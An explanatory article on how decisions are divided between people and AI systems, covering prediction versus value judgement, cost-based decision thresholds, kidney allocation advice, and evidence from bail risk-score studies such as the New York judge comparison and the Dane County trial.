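# Which decisions should be made by humans and which by AI systems

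## What it means to give a decision to a person or a machine

Any organisation that uses software to sort, score or recommend has to settle whether a person, the software or some combination of the two decides. Banks face the question over loans, hospitals over scans, courts over bail and employers over job applications. Engineers have studied it since the mid-twentieth century under the name "function allocation", at first for aircraft and control rooms. Psychologists and economists came to it independently. Here, "machine" means anything from a score sheet on which a clerk adds up points to a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text.

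A decision consists of several jobs, and different parties can do them, though people often treat the question as a choice between a human and a machine.

### The parts of one decision

Suppose the police have arrested a man for burglary and his trial is three months away. A judge must decide whether he waits at home or in jail.

Somebody first has to gather information: the charge, earlier convictions, missed court dates, and whether the defendant has a job and a fixed address. A court officer can do this by interview, and a program can do much of it by searching records.

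The next step is prediction, which means estimating an unknown fact. The judge wants to know how likely the man is to miss his trial or commit another crime if he goes home. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *A Simple Tool to Start Making Decisions with the Help of AI*, define prediction as "using information you have to generate information you don't have". This definition covers the present as well as the future, so working out whether a burglar or a cat has set off an alarm is also prediction.

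Predictions about people are often expressed as a risk score, a number or category that ranks people by their estimated chance of a bad outcome. Such scores are older than computers. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 parolees by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. He took 21 facts about each man, such as his age and number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable or unfavourable signs for success on parole. Three prison psychiatrists also gave their opinions. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success, were markedly worse at predicting failure, and left a sizable fraction of the cases undecided.

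A risk score alone cannot settle the burglary case. Suppose everyone accepts that the man has a 30 per cent chance of committing another crime before trial. One judge releases him because it would be a grave wrong, in that judge's view, to jail someone who would probably have harmed nobody. Another gives more weight to the next possible victim and keeps him in jail. The judges differ in their value judgement, which is their view of how good or bad each possible result would be, so they would still disagree even if they were more confident in the 30 per cent figure.

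Economists write this separation into the standard formula for choice under uncertainty. In the notation of Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, the decision-maker picks the action $x$ that solves

$$\max_{x \in X} \int u(x,\theta)\, dF(\theta \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ is the unknown fact (the man would offend, or he would not) and $s$ is the signal the decision-maker has received about it. $F(\theta \mid s)$ gives the probabilities given that signal, and $u(x,\theta)$ is the payoff, or how good it is to have done $x$ if $\theta$ is true. The formula weights each payoff by its probability and picks the action with the highest average. A prediction supplies $F$ but not $u$. Textbooks usually treat $u$ as known, but the three economists assume that someone has to work it out, which takes time and effort, and they call this work "judgment". Their example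 is a bank that checks card payments. The bank approves a payment it knows is honest and refuses one it knows is fraudulent. It needs to know how bad it is to turn away an honest customer, compared with paying a thief, only when it is unsure which kind of payment it has.

The fourth step is choosing whether to release the defendant, release him on conditions, or detain him. If the choice depends on a predicted probability, someone must set the threshold above which the court (or bank, or hospital) acts. Afterwards, someone must answer for the result by giving reasons, hearing the appeal, and taking the blame if the defendant burgles another house or loses his job because he was jailed needlessly.

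A different party could do each of these jobs. A court office could assemble the file, a vendor's software could estimate the risk, the legislature could fix the threshold by statute, and the judge could choose and then answer to an appeal court. If software took over the choice, the legislature would still set the threshold. But a program cannot lose its post or face voters, so the duty to answer for the choice stays with people, whether or not anyone has specified who.

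### Two ways to be wrong

A decision of this kind can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is acting against someone who would have caused no harm, as when a court jails a man who would have returned for trial and committed no crime. A false negative is failing to act against someone who then causes harm.

Home burglar alarms show the trade-off between false alarms and missed burglars. Agrawal and colleagues report that more than 97 per cent of the time an alarm goes off, there is no intruder. A security company that sends a guard every time will never ignore a real burglar, but nearly all its journeys will be wasted. If it waits for stronger evidence, it will make fewer journeys but miss some burglars. Moving the threshold reduces one error by increasing the other, whereas a better prediction can reduce both. A camera that recognises the family and the dog would improve the prediction,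 but many householders do not want cameras all over the house. Some would rather put up with more false alarms, so even deciding how good the prediction should be involves a value judgement.

### Five ways to share a decision

Decision authority is the right to make the final choice. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, which the rules confer, from real authority, which belongs to whoever in fact determines the result. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) applies their model to people who work alongside AI. Different people can hold the two kinds of authority. If a judge has two minutes for each case and signs whatever the score indicates, the judge has formal authority, but whoever designed the score and set its threshold has real authority.

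A decision can be given to people or machines in five basic ways. In the oldest, a person decides alone, as when a shopkeeper lets a regular customer pay next week because of what she knows about him.

At the other extreme the machine decides alone, as when a lender's software accepts or rejects a credit application and no employee looks at it. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) point out in *Artificial Intelligence* that this works only if someone can specify in advance what to do for every prediction the machine might produce. That is easiest when there are only two possible actions, as in most automated decisions. The lender's managers still made a value judgement, but they made it earlier, when they set the rule.

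In the third arrangement, the machine advises and a person decides. For example, a light in the wing mirror warns that there is probably a car in the blind spot, and the driver decides whether to change lanes.

Under deferral, the machine decides some cases and passes the rest to a person. A bank's software might approve ordinary card payments and send unusual ones to an employee, who calls the cardholder. The employee never sees the payments that the software approved, so she is unlikely to notice if it consistently misses some kind of fraud.

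Finally, the machine may decide while a person can override it, departing from what it recommends or has begun to do. A partly self-driving car steers and brakes until the driver takes the wheel. This resembles advice but differs in what happens when the person does nothing. If a score only advises the judge, the man stays where he is until she rules, but if she has only an override, the machine's answer takes effect unless she steps in.

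For their 2019 paper *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan surveyed Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs, about 100 tasks. Respondents chose among four degrees of delegation, from no AI help to full automation. The average answer did not favour full automation for any task, and the most popular choice was for a person to lead with AI assistance. The evidence is thin because only about ten people rated each task, they agreed with one another very little, and most of them answered before they could have used a capable chatbot. A preference for keeping control also does not show that people decide better when they have it.

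### From Fitts's list to cheap prediction

Systematic study of the question began in 1951, when ten psychologists under Paul Fitts advised the American board that was planning the future air traffic control system. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), credited people with six advantages over the machines of the day: detecting faint light and sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large long-term memory, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. It rated machines better at fast and forceful responses, repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and calculation, and doing many things at once. The psychologists wrote that they "cannot foresee what machines can be built to do", but engineers still cite the list, often as if it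 were permanent. The psychologists' caution was justified, because software has long been able to recognise faces, and perceiving patterns is no longer something that only people do well.

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether an expert or a fixed formula predicts better when given the same facts about a patient or a prisoner. He found about 20 studies, and in every one, by Grove and Meehl's account, the formula did as well or better. Their later count covered 136 studies. The formula won clearly in 64, the experts won clearly in 8, and the other 64 were roughly level, where a clear win meant a gap about as large as 60 per cent correct against 50. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put the formula's average advantage at about 10 per cent, even though most of the studies gave the experts extra information. Where the two were roughly level, the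 formula's main merit is that it costs less. These studies compared only predictions, so even if a formula forecasts reoffending better than a parole board, the board still has to decide how much reoffending to tolerate.

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum claimed in 1976 that there are decisions people should never give to computers, however capable the computers become.

In the late 2010s, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb described recent AI as a fall in the price of prediction, much as the spreadsheet was a fall in the price of arithmetic. The spreadsheet took over the bookkeeper's recalculations and made accountants more productive. Similarly, they argue, cheaper prediction makes it more worthwhile to know what one wants, provided that this is not too hard to work out. Their model assumes that only people can work it out, so it is not evidence that machines never will.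 The line between predicting and working out what one wants is also less clear in practice than in the model. Agrawal and colleagues themselves describe cars that learn to drive by predicting what a human driver would do. Such a car learns the drivers' skill and also their view of how much risk is worth taking to save a few seconds, without anyone having to write that view down.

### Decisions that AI agents take in 2026

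By 2026 ordinary companies were letting AI agents make some decisions. These agents are programs that can plan and carry out multi-step tasks with limited human involvement. *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a briefing from the research centre MIT CISR, describes One New Zealand, a telephone company that had more than fifty agents at work early that year. Those that deal with customers can upgrade a plan or open a support ticket, and they resolve more than 60 per cent of the questions customers ask in the company's app. The briefing relies on interviews with executives and material the company approved, and it gives no error rate.

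Before the agents started, the managers made the main value judgement, which was that the company must never get a price wrong for a customer. They used that rule to work out which customer requests an agent could settle and which needed a person, and people deal with the exceptions.

The company chose differently for the network's power supply. An agent analyses the data and recommends how to manage power use, but people decide, because the choice involves weighing reliability against cost, customers' experience and plans for the infrastructure. The company puts no agent into service without a named owner in the business who answers for the result. For the agent that reconciles the accounts, that owner was the chief financial officer.

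## Stating the aim of the decision and the cost of each error

Managers at One New Zealand could sort customers' requests because they had already decided which mistake the company would not tolerate. Anyone who divides decisions between people and machines similarly needs to start by stating the aim of the decision, who suffers from each kind of error, whether the error is reversible, and how predictable the outcome is.

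### A written statement for one decision

Kidney transplants in the United States show what such a statement contains. When a donor dies, a regional organisation offers each kidney to compatible patients one at a time, in an order set by national rules. The kidney deteriorates during this process. In 2023, nearly 30 per cent of kidneys recovered from dead donors never reached a patient. If the organisation's staff expect the offers to take too long, they can place the kidney out of sequence. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, built a system to advise staff when to do this.

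The aim is to get usable kidneys to patients without needlessly skipping patients in the queue. A false positive means allocating a kidney out of sequence when the queue would have placed it, which harms the patient who was next in line. A false negative means keeping a kidney in the queue until nobody can use it, which harms whoever would have received it. Because the two errors harm different patients, no patient can weigh one against the other on their own behalf.

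Letting a kidney spoil is also irreversible, whereas a patient whom the staff passed over stays on the list and may get another offer. In the researchers' test data, the best model correctly predicted whether a kidney would find a taker within the first 100 offers 81.5 per cent of the time. Always guessing "yes" would have been right 65.5 per cent of the time.

An error is reversible only if somebody notices it in time. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan can approve it next month if the applicant complains. But if a court jails a man needlessly, he cannot prove that he would have behaved well if free, and he cannot get back the months he spent in jail.

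### The threshold rule

In the burglary case, let $p$ be the predicted probability that the man will offend if the judge releases him. Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of jailing a man who would have done no harm, and $C_{FN}$ the cost of releasing a man who then offends. Suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Jailing him is a mistake with probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. Releasing him has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Jail is the less costly choice when $(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN}$, which rearranges to

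$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

The risk threshold for detention depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. Suppose the man's risk of offending is 35 per cent. If the errors are equally bad, the threshold is 1/(1+1), or 50 per cent, so he goes home. If a missed offence is three times as bad as a needless detention, the threshold is 1/(1+3), or 25 per cent, so he goes to jail.

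Jailing 100 such men would mean 65 needless detentions, and releasing them would mean that 35 offend. If the two errors count equally, releasing them is better. If a missed offence counts three times as much as a needless detention, the 35 count as 105, and jailing them is better. The decision reverses although the prediction stays the same, so whoever sets the weights makes the value judgement.

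The rule can require acting on something that probably will not happen, such as refusing a large card payment that is probably legitimate, an example from Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). Elkan also notes that standard learning programs, which aim for the highest accuracy, in effect use a threshold of 50 per cent. An organisation that installs one without discussing costs therefore treats the two errors as equally bad. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes that security teams use the formula above to set the threshold when deciding which software warnings to investigate.

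The rule works only with real probabilities. A figure of 35 per cent qualifies only if about 35 of every 100 people who receive it go on to offend, and a score of 7 out of 10 is not a probability at all. A probability that is accurate in one place may also be inaccurate elsewhere. Suppose a vendor builds a tool in a county where 20 per cent of released defendants offend, and a court uses it in a county where only 10 per cent do. If offenders are otherwise alike in the two counties, and so are non-offenders, Elkan's correction lowers 35 per cent to about 19 per cent. With a threshold of 25 per cent, a court that skipped the correction would jail a man it should release under its own rule.

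### Putting a figure on each error

The costs must share one scale, which need not be money, and one starting point. Elkan warns that people easily mix starting points. In his loan example, a customer who repays brings the bank a profit of 1 and a customer who defaults costs it 5. If outcomes are measured from the bank's position before it chooses, a refusal counts as zero, so the bank should refuse when the chance of default exceeds one in six, or about 17 per cent. If an analyst counts the profit both as a gain from lending and as a cost of refusing, the threshold rises to two in seven, or about 29 per cent, and the bank would make loans on which it should expect to lose money.

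Correct decisions can also do harm, since jail harms a man who would have offended as well as one who would not. An older form of the rule, which *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) traces to Angstrom in 1922, allows for this. Acting costs $C$ whatever happens, as when a fruit grower pays to heat an orchard whether or not the frost comes. Failing to act loses $L$ if the harm occurs. If the probability of harm is $p$, acting is right when $pL > C$, so the threshold for $p$ is $C/L$.

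Stevenson and Mayson (2022), in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, tried to measure both quantities for detention before trial. They asked people questions such as whether they would rather spend a month in jail or suffer a burglary. The median respondent thought a day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. The answers varied little by race, gender or class, or by whether people had been in jail or been victims of crime.

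On those figures, if a court jails someone for a month to prevent an aggravated assault, $C$ equals $L$ and the threshold is 100 per cent, which no prediction comes near. Among defendants in the highest risk group of one widely used tool, 2.5 per cent were rearrested for a violent offence within a month, so a court would have to jail forty of them for a month to expect to prevent one such offence. That would be worthwhile only if the offence were at least forty times as bad as the month in jail.

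A survey that asks people to imagine suffering can measure it only roughly. This one also leaves out the public fear that crime causes, the expense of jails and the risk that a defendant flees. Rearrest figures, in turn, miss the crimes that police never solve. But even if the true rate of violent offending were ten times the rearrest rate, it would be only 25 per cent. A court could still justify detention if it feared a killing, since $L$ would then be far larger, but it would need evidence about that particular danger.

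### Who may set the costs

American constitutional law permits detention when the government's interest in safety "outweighs" the defendant's interest in liberty. Stevenson and Mayson point out that the law gives no method for weighing the two, so each jurisdiction and each court has to choose a threshold, whether or not anyone states it. A legislature has a better claim to set the threshold, because the state jails people in the public's name and voters can remove legislators. But legislators may be tempted to discount the suffering of people under arrest, as Stevenson and Mayson suspect happens now, so courts must still check the legislature's threshold against defendants' rights.

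A firm can properly set the cost of each error when it bears both losses itself, as a shop does when it decides how much stock to order. A bank bears the loss on a bad loan, but when it turns away a sound applicant, it loses only the profit, while the applicant may lose a house. Lawmakers therefore have reason to limit the bank's freedom to set these costs.

If both errors would fall on the same person, that person has the strongest claim to decide how to weigh them. Kidney patients already have this kind of choice. Under national policy, staff may offer the kidneys that score worst on a standard quality index only to patients who have agreed in writing beforehand, so each patient can decide whether to accept a poorer kidney sooner or wait longer for a better one.

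Pollack and colleagues, rather than patients, chose the weights for deciding when a kidney should leave the queue. They counted a needless departure as half as bad as keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the queue. This sets the threshold at 0.5/(0.5+1), so a kidney leaves when the chance that the first 100 offers will fail exceeds one third. Excluding the poorest kidneys, their most accurate model identified 3,300 of the 4,944 hard-to-place kidneys in the test data and needlessly diverted 1,870 of the other 13,612. Equal weights would raise the threshold to one half, so fewer kidneys would bypass the patients at the head of the queue and more would risk going to waste. The researchers suggest that studies of clinicians and organ staff could inform the weights, but the patients on the list have at least as good a claim to be heard.

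### What the prediction leaves out

The rule also assumes that the machine predicts what matters, but often it predicts only part of it. Economists call the decision-maker's aims that the prediction leaves out "omitted payoffs". *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) raises this problem for bail, where an algorithm may predict crime in general while a judge cares especially about violent crime, or about racial inequity, which people measure in conflicting ways.

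The same thing happens on a video site. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) write in *The Inversion Problem* that a recommender system predicts clicks while its builders hope to identify preferences, and people can click mindlessly. The system might predict a viewer's next click almost perfectly and still keep her up until two in the morning with videos she wishes she had skipped. Moving the threshold would not help her, because $p$ is the probability that she will click on a video, not that she will be glad she watched it.

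The kidney machine has a similar gap. It predicts whether somebody will accept a kidney early, but not how well the transplant will work. Transplant teams have often refused kidneys from donors with high creatinine, a sign of acute injury, although recent studies suggest that some of these kidneys last as well as others. A machine that learns from past refusals will correctly predict that such kidneys are hard to place as long as teams keep refusing them. Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent compare 113 of their machine's rules with the medical literature. The agent proposed reversing eight, six of which concerned acute kidney injury. This is weak confirmation, because the researchers had told the agent to prioritize the creatinine rules and let it choose most of the literature.

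An employee who departs from a machine's recommendation may be serving a proper aim that the machine leaves out, but some of the aims people add are improper. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) gives the examples of a loan manager who is prejudiced against certain groups and a hiring manager who disregards the firm's affirmative action policy. Unless the firm has written down its aims beforehand, it cannot check a departure against them, and almost any departure can pass as good judgement.

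### Two published ways to screen decisions

Managers with hundreds of decisions to sort want a quicker method than writing a full statement for each. In *When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To*, Dhar (2016) maps decisions by predictability (how much better than chance the best current systems do) and cost per error. An upward-sloping line, the "automation frontier", divides the map, so the more an error costs, the more predictable the outcome must be before a machine decides alone.

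High-frequency trading can be left to machines because each mistake costs little, even though prices are barely predictable. In 2016, diabetes prediction was better left to doctors because a missed case could lead to a patient losing a limb, and a false alarm could lead to needless drugs or tests. A decision can move from one to the other as data improve or as the law changes who pays for mistakes.

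Dhar based the map on 25 years of building prediction systems, and he leaves the user to decide exactly where the line runs. His measure of predictability also compares the machine with chance, but the useful comparison is with the person who would otherwise decide. He puts long-term investing near the unpredictable end, yet notes that people typically do no better than chance at it either. So an unpredictable outcome is not enough reason to keep a person in charge.

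The matrix in MIT CISR's June 2026 briefing replaces predictability with ambiguity, meaning how clearly the data determine the answer. Its other axis is risk, which covers how much damage a mistake does and how hard it is to reverse. Decisions at One New Zealand illustrate all four combinations.

| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Advice | Example at One New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | Automate, and have a person watch for patterns | Choosing the audience for a marketing campaign |
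| Consequential | Low | High | Let the machine act within limits; people handle exceptions | Upgrading a customer's plan |
| Exploratory | High | Low | Let staff experiment | Drafting ideas and content for a campaign |
| Strategic | High | High | People lead, with analysis from the machine | Managing the network's power use |

The company has been more cautious than the table suggests. An agent cut the time to create an audience by 60 per cent, but marketers still review the result before a campaign starts, and new agents begin with small groups. Classifications also go out of date. The marketing teams are now developing agents to run whole campaigns and adjust them to customers' behaviour, which MIT CISR treats as a move from exploratory to strategic.

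The company's rule that it must never get a price wrong is an extreme case of the threshold rule. Taken literally, it makes the cost of a wrong price infinite and the threshold zero, so an agent must hand over any request that has any chance of resulting in a wrong price. Handing over the request helps only if the employee is less likely to get the price wrong.

The matrix is based on thirty interviews at nine companies, which can show how managers think about these choices but not whether the choices worked. MIT CISR's *Decision Rights, Autonomy, and Value in the Agentic AI Enterprise* describes a current research project and acknowledges that there is limited empirical evidence on the question. Other researchers use longer lists of criteria. In *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024) add how much a task varies, whether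 it depends on knowledge that experts have never written down, and whether workers need to keep the skill. They have tried their criteria on only three scientific tasks.

Kidney allocation is hard to place on either Dhar's map or the matrix. Errors are serious and predictions are imperfect, so a cautious user of the map would leave the decision to people. On the matrix, the decision could be strategic, in which case people would also lead, or consequential, in which case the machine could act within limits. The answer depends on which kidney the user has in mind. Pollack and colleagues found that two simple models confidently gave the same advice on 79 per cent of kidneys, and that the advice was right for about 85 per cent of those. When only one model was confident, its advice was right for 57 or 61 per cent, depending on the model. The models confidently agreed on about 94 per cent or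 more of the best and the poorest kidneys, but on only 56 per cent of those in the quality band just above the poorest. Giving all kidney decisions the same position would therefore misplace many of them.

Both schemes also lean towards human control when errors are serious and the answer is unclear, but waiting for a person can do harm, because a kidney deteriorates in the meantime. A single axis for cost or risk does not separate the harm to the patient whom staff pass over from the harm to the patient who would have received a wasted kidney. Neither scheme tests whether the past decisions in the data were good. If transplant teams habitually refuse one kind of kidney, the outcome will look predictable on Dhar's map and unambiguous on the matrix, even if the refusals are a mistake.

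## Comparing human and machine predictions on the same cases

Criminal courts seem well suited to comparing human and machine predictions because the prediction is concrete and the records are plentiful. Kleinberg and colleagues note in their bail study that judges make jail-or-release decisions millions of times a year, and that each one depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. A fair comparison is still hard, and the two most careful bail studies have opposing results.

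Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review this research in *Man and Machine* (2026) and separate three questions that people often confuse: whether a tool predicts the outcome at all, whether it predicts better than an unaided judge, and whether judges decide better when they have it. A tool can predict fairly well but still do worse than the judge, and even a tool that predicts better won't affect decisions if the judge ignores it.

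Their notation shows where the two can differ. Let $Y$ be what the defendant in fact does, and let $X$ be the facts on record, such as age, charges and earlier convictions. The machine's prediction $\hat{Y}_M$ and the judge's prediction $\hat{Y}_H$ are then

$$\hat{Y}_M = f(X), \qquad \hat{Y}_H = g(X, U, \varepsilon)$$

Here $U$ is useful information that only the judge sees, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo. The noise term $\varepsilon$ covers factors that sway the judge but reveal little or nothing, such as the defendant's manner or the judge's tiredness. The functions $f$ and $g$ describe how the machine and the judge, respectively, turn information into a prediction. The machine applies the same $f$ every time, but a judge may weigh the same facts differently from day to day.

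So the judge knows more but is also more easily distracted, and only data on outcomes can show which matters more. For example, remorse belongs in $U$ if remorseful defendants behave better after release, and in $\varepsilon$ if they do not. Judges cannot tell which by introspection, because remorse looks the same to them in both cases.

### Whether the tool predicts at all

The share of correct predictions is a poor measure of how well a person or program predicts. If fewer than 5 per cent of arrested people reoffend, a program that always predicts "no" is right more than 95 per cent of the time but identifies none of the people who will reoffend.

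Researchers therefore usually report the AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the chance that the tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen person who went on to offend than to a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half. For example, if two offenders scored 6 and 3, and three people who did not offend scored 5, 2 and 1, the tool ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly (it fails only on the 3 and the 5), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The measure needs no threshold, so researchers can compare tools without first agreeing on how bad each error is.

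Dyevre and Shahvaroughi collect the figures from earlier reviews. Six pretrial tools had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. Nine sentencing tools ranged from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82, but the range narrowed to 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. An older survey of 68 studies in thirteen countries found average AUCs of 0.66 for offending in general, 0.72 for violent offending and 0.74 for sexual offending. A typical tool ranks about two pairs in three correctly, so it has real predictive power but still makes many mistakes.

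The threshold rule needs probabilities that match the observed frequencies, a property called calibration. A tool can have a good AUC without being calibrated, because the AUC depends only on the ranking. If a vendor halved every probability its tool produced, the AUC would stay the same, but a court with a threshold of 25 per cent would release people whose true risk was 40 per cent. Very few validation studies report calibration, so a court often cannot tell whether it can take a tool's percentages literally.

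The recorded outcome may also be wrong. Most studies count rearrests or convictions, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. Courts record missed hearings themselves, so findings about failure to appear deserve more confidence.

Most of the tools are also simple. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges, adds up weighted points for a person's age and eight facts about their criminal history. The company that sells COMPAS, another well-known risk score, publishes little about how the score works, but attempts to reconstruct it suggest it is also close to a weighted sum. Modern machine learning does not clearly predict crime better than such sums, perhaps because a short list of facts contains few complicated patterns.

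None of these figures shows whether a tool predicts better than a judge. Judges decide cases without scoring defendants, so there is no ranking from which to calculate a judge's AUC.

### The outcomes nobody sees

The obvious way to compare a judge with a machine is to run the machine on old cases and check its advice against the judge's decisions. Suppose an analyst does this for 1,000 past defendants and gets the following results, which are invented for illustration.

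| | Judge released | Judge jailed |
|---|---|---|
| Machine would release | 500 people, of whom 50 offended | 100 people, outcome unknown |
| Machine would jail | 100 people, of whom 40 offended | 300 people, outcome unknown |

The judge released 600 people, and 90 of them offended. The machine would also have released 600, including 100 whom the judge jailed (the top right cell). The analyst has to estimate how many of those 100 would have offended. The machine rated them as low risk, as it did the 500 people in the next cell, 10 per cent of whom offended. If the same rate applies to the 100, the machine's total would be 50 + 10, or 60, which is a third fewer than the judge's with the same number of people in jail.

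But the judge jailed those 100 people despite their records and may have had good reason. Perhaps many of them had threatened a witness. If 70 of them would have offended, the machine's total is 120, a third more than the judge's. The data fit both possibilities because of the selective labels problem, which arises when outcomes are visible only for people who received one of the possible decisions, and the decision-maker chose who they were.

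The only uncertainty comes from the 100 people whom the judge jailed and the machine would release, so the machine's total must lie between 50 and 150. The 300 people whom both would jail drop out of the comparison. The judge released the 100 whom only the machine would jail, so the court knows what they did. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls the same imbalance from advising a company that made very small loans. He could easily check the cases where the machine was stricter than the loan officers, but where it was more generous, there had been no loan and so no repayment to observe.

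Some researchers estimate how people who were not released would have behaved from the behaviour of released people with the same score, and acknowledge the limitation, as a study of Virginia's sentencing data did. This method is safe only if $U$ did not affect the judge's choice.

A second difficulty is that decisions can also depend on goals other than the predicted outcome, known as omitted payoffs. A judge who sends a low-risk offender to prison may have estimated the risk correctly but wanted to punish a serious crime, so it would be unfair to count the sentence as a mistaken forecast.

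### Lay people against COMPAS

An experiment can avoid both difficulties by using paid participants instead of judges. Researchers take defendants whose later conduct they know, describe each in a few lines and ask the participants to predict what happened. The participants get the same kind of facts as the machine and have no reason to do anything but predict.

In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid ran the best-known test of this kind, comparing COMPAS with people recruited online. Courts had been using COMPAS for years by then, and *Psychological AI* reports that they have consulted it for more than a million defendants. COMPAS predicted no more accurately than the online workers, who were poorly paid and had little or no experience of the task.

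Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think that the experiment's design inflated the volunteers' accuracy. Participants learned immediately whether each prediction was right and could adjust the next one. A judge may wait months to learn what a released defendant did, and never learns what a jailed defendant would have done. Later experiments without instant feedback found that people were considerably less accurate. The volunteers also read only short, relevant and consistent descriptions, whereas a judge has to pick the useful facts out of police reports, victims' statements and lawyers' arguments. In the notation above, the experiment removed most of $\varepsilon$, which is the main reason to expect people to predict badly.

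The result gives more reason to doubt COMPAS than to trust judges. If strangers with a little practice can predict as well as an expensive tool, the tool gets little from the record that they cannot.

### Lenient and strict judges in New York

Kleinberg and colleagues studied real judges' decisions and found a way to recover many of the outcomes that were missing because defendants had been jailed. They could do this because the New York courts in their data assigned cases to judges at random, and some judges released more people than others.

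Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, a strict one releases 80, and cases are assigned to them at random, so their defendants are alike on average. An algorithm then chooses which 10 of the lenient judge's 90 it would have jailed. All 90 were released, so their later conduct is on record. If the remaining 80 committed fewer offences than the 80 released by the strict judge, the algorithm chose its ten extra detentions better than the strict judge did.

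Using New York cases also reduced the problem of omitted payoffs, because the law required judges there to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, not how much punishment a defendant deserved. The economists checked that their results also held if judges considered a defendant's job or marriage.

The economists made their predictions with gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. They then simulated a court that always followed the predictions. Crime fell by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or detention fell by up to 41.9 per cent with the same amount of crime. The algorithm could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities. "Crime" here chiefly means failing to appear in court, so the first figure does not imply a similar fall in offences such as robbery.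 There are also no data on what defendants jailed by even the most lenient judges would have done if released, so the economists tried a range of assumptions about them.

The data also show that strict judges drew their extra detentions from the whole range of predicted risk, rather than from the riskiest people whom lenient judges would have released. Judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor crimes and to treat low-risk people accused of serious crimes as dangerous. This fits older research on how judges simplify. In an experiment by Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton, a rule that used only two factors best described the bail decisions of about three quarters of the participants.

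Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second algorithm to predict what the judges would decide, rather than what defendants would do afterwards. Its decisions led to less crime than the judges' own. Such an algorithm learns how judges usually respond to the record and drops whatever else moved them in a particular case, including both the information only the judge sees ($U$) and distractions ($\varepsilon$). If that information had improved decisions more than the distractions harmed them, dropping both should have made the decisions worse. The researchers conclude that judges respond to noise as if it were signal, and they report similar results in a national dataset.

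Ashesh Rambachan later reanalysed the New York data while assuming less about what the judges wanted. A judge who releases many risky people may predict misconduct well but strongly dislike needless detention. Rambachan looked for mistakes that such preferences would not explain, and estimated that at least 20 per cent of the judges make systematic errors in predicting misconduct, though the others may make them too. Letting an algorithm decide only where judges made systematic mistakes gave better results than leaving every decision to the judges. Whether it also did better when it made every decision depended on how much weight was given to each kind of error.

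### The trial in Dane County

The New York comparison was done entirely on a computer, and no judge there saw the algorithm's advice. The first randomised trial of a risk score with real judges took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the PSA's development, also partly funded the trial.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which a clerk numbered each case as it arrived and staff calculated the PSA for all of them. The judge received a printout with the scores and a recommendation only if the case number was even. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job, family or past. The judge then chose between a signature bond, a signed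 promise to return, and cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to go free.

The trial faces the selective labels problem too, but random assignment removes much of it. Because the two groups are alike, they contain about the same share of people who would cause no harm on a signature bond. If judges with the score give signature bonds to more of these people, they must impose cash bail on that many fewer. Researchers can therefore estimate the difference in unnecessary cash bail without knowing which people on cash bail would have caused no harm.

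In the early counts, judges gave signature bonds to 705 of 943 people when they did not have the score, and 211 of the 705 went on to commit a new crime. When they had the score, they gave signature bonds to 705 of 948 people, and 202 of the 705 committed a new crime. False negatives therefore fell from 22.4 to 21.3 per cent of all cases. The share of people who received a signature bond and committed no new crime rose from 52.4 to 53.1 per cent, so false positives must have fallen by about 0.7 points. In total, there were about 1.7 fewer errors per hundred cases with the score, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups of this size.

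Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a slightly updated version of the same 1,891 cases. The score did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy on failure to appear, new crime or new violent crime, each analysed separately. One reason is that it changed few decisions. Judges' decisions differed from the recommendation in 30.1 per cent of cases when they had not seen it and in 24.5 per cent when they had. Even if all the extra agreements had corrected mistakes, errors would have fallen by fewer than six per hundred cases. There was also no good evidence that judges knew when to override the recommendation.

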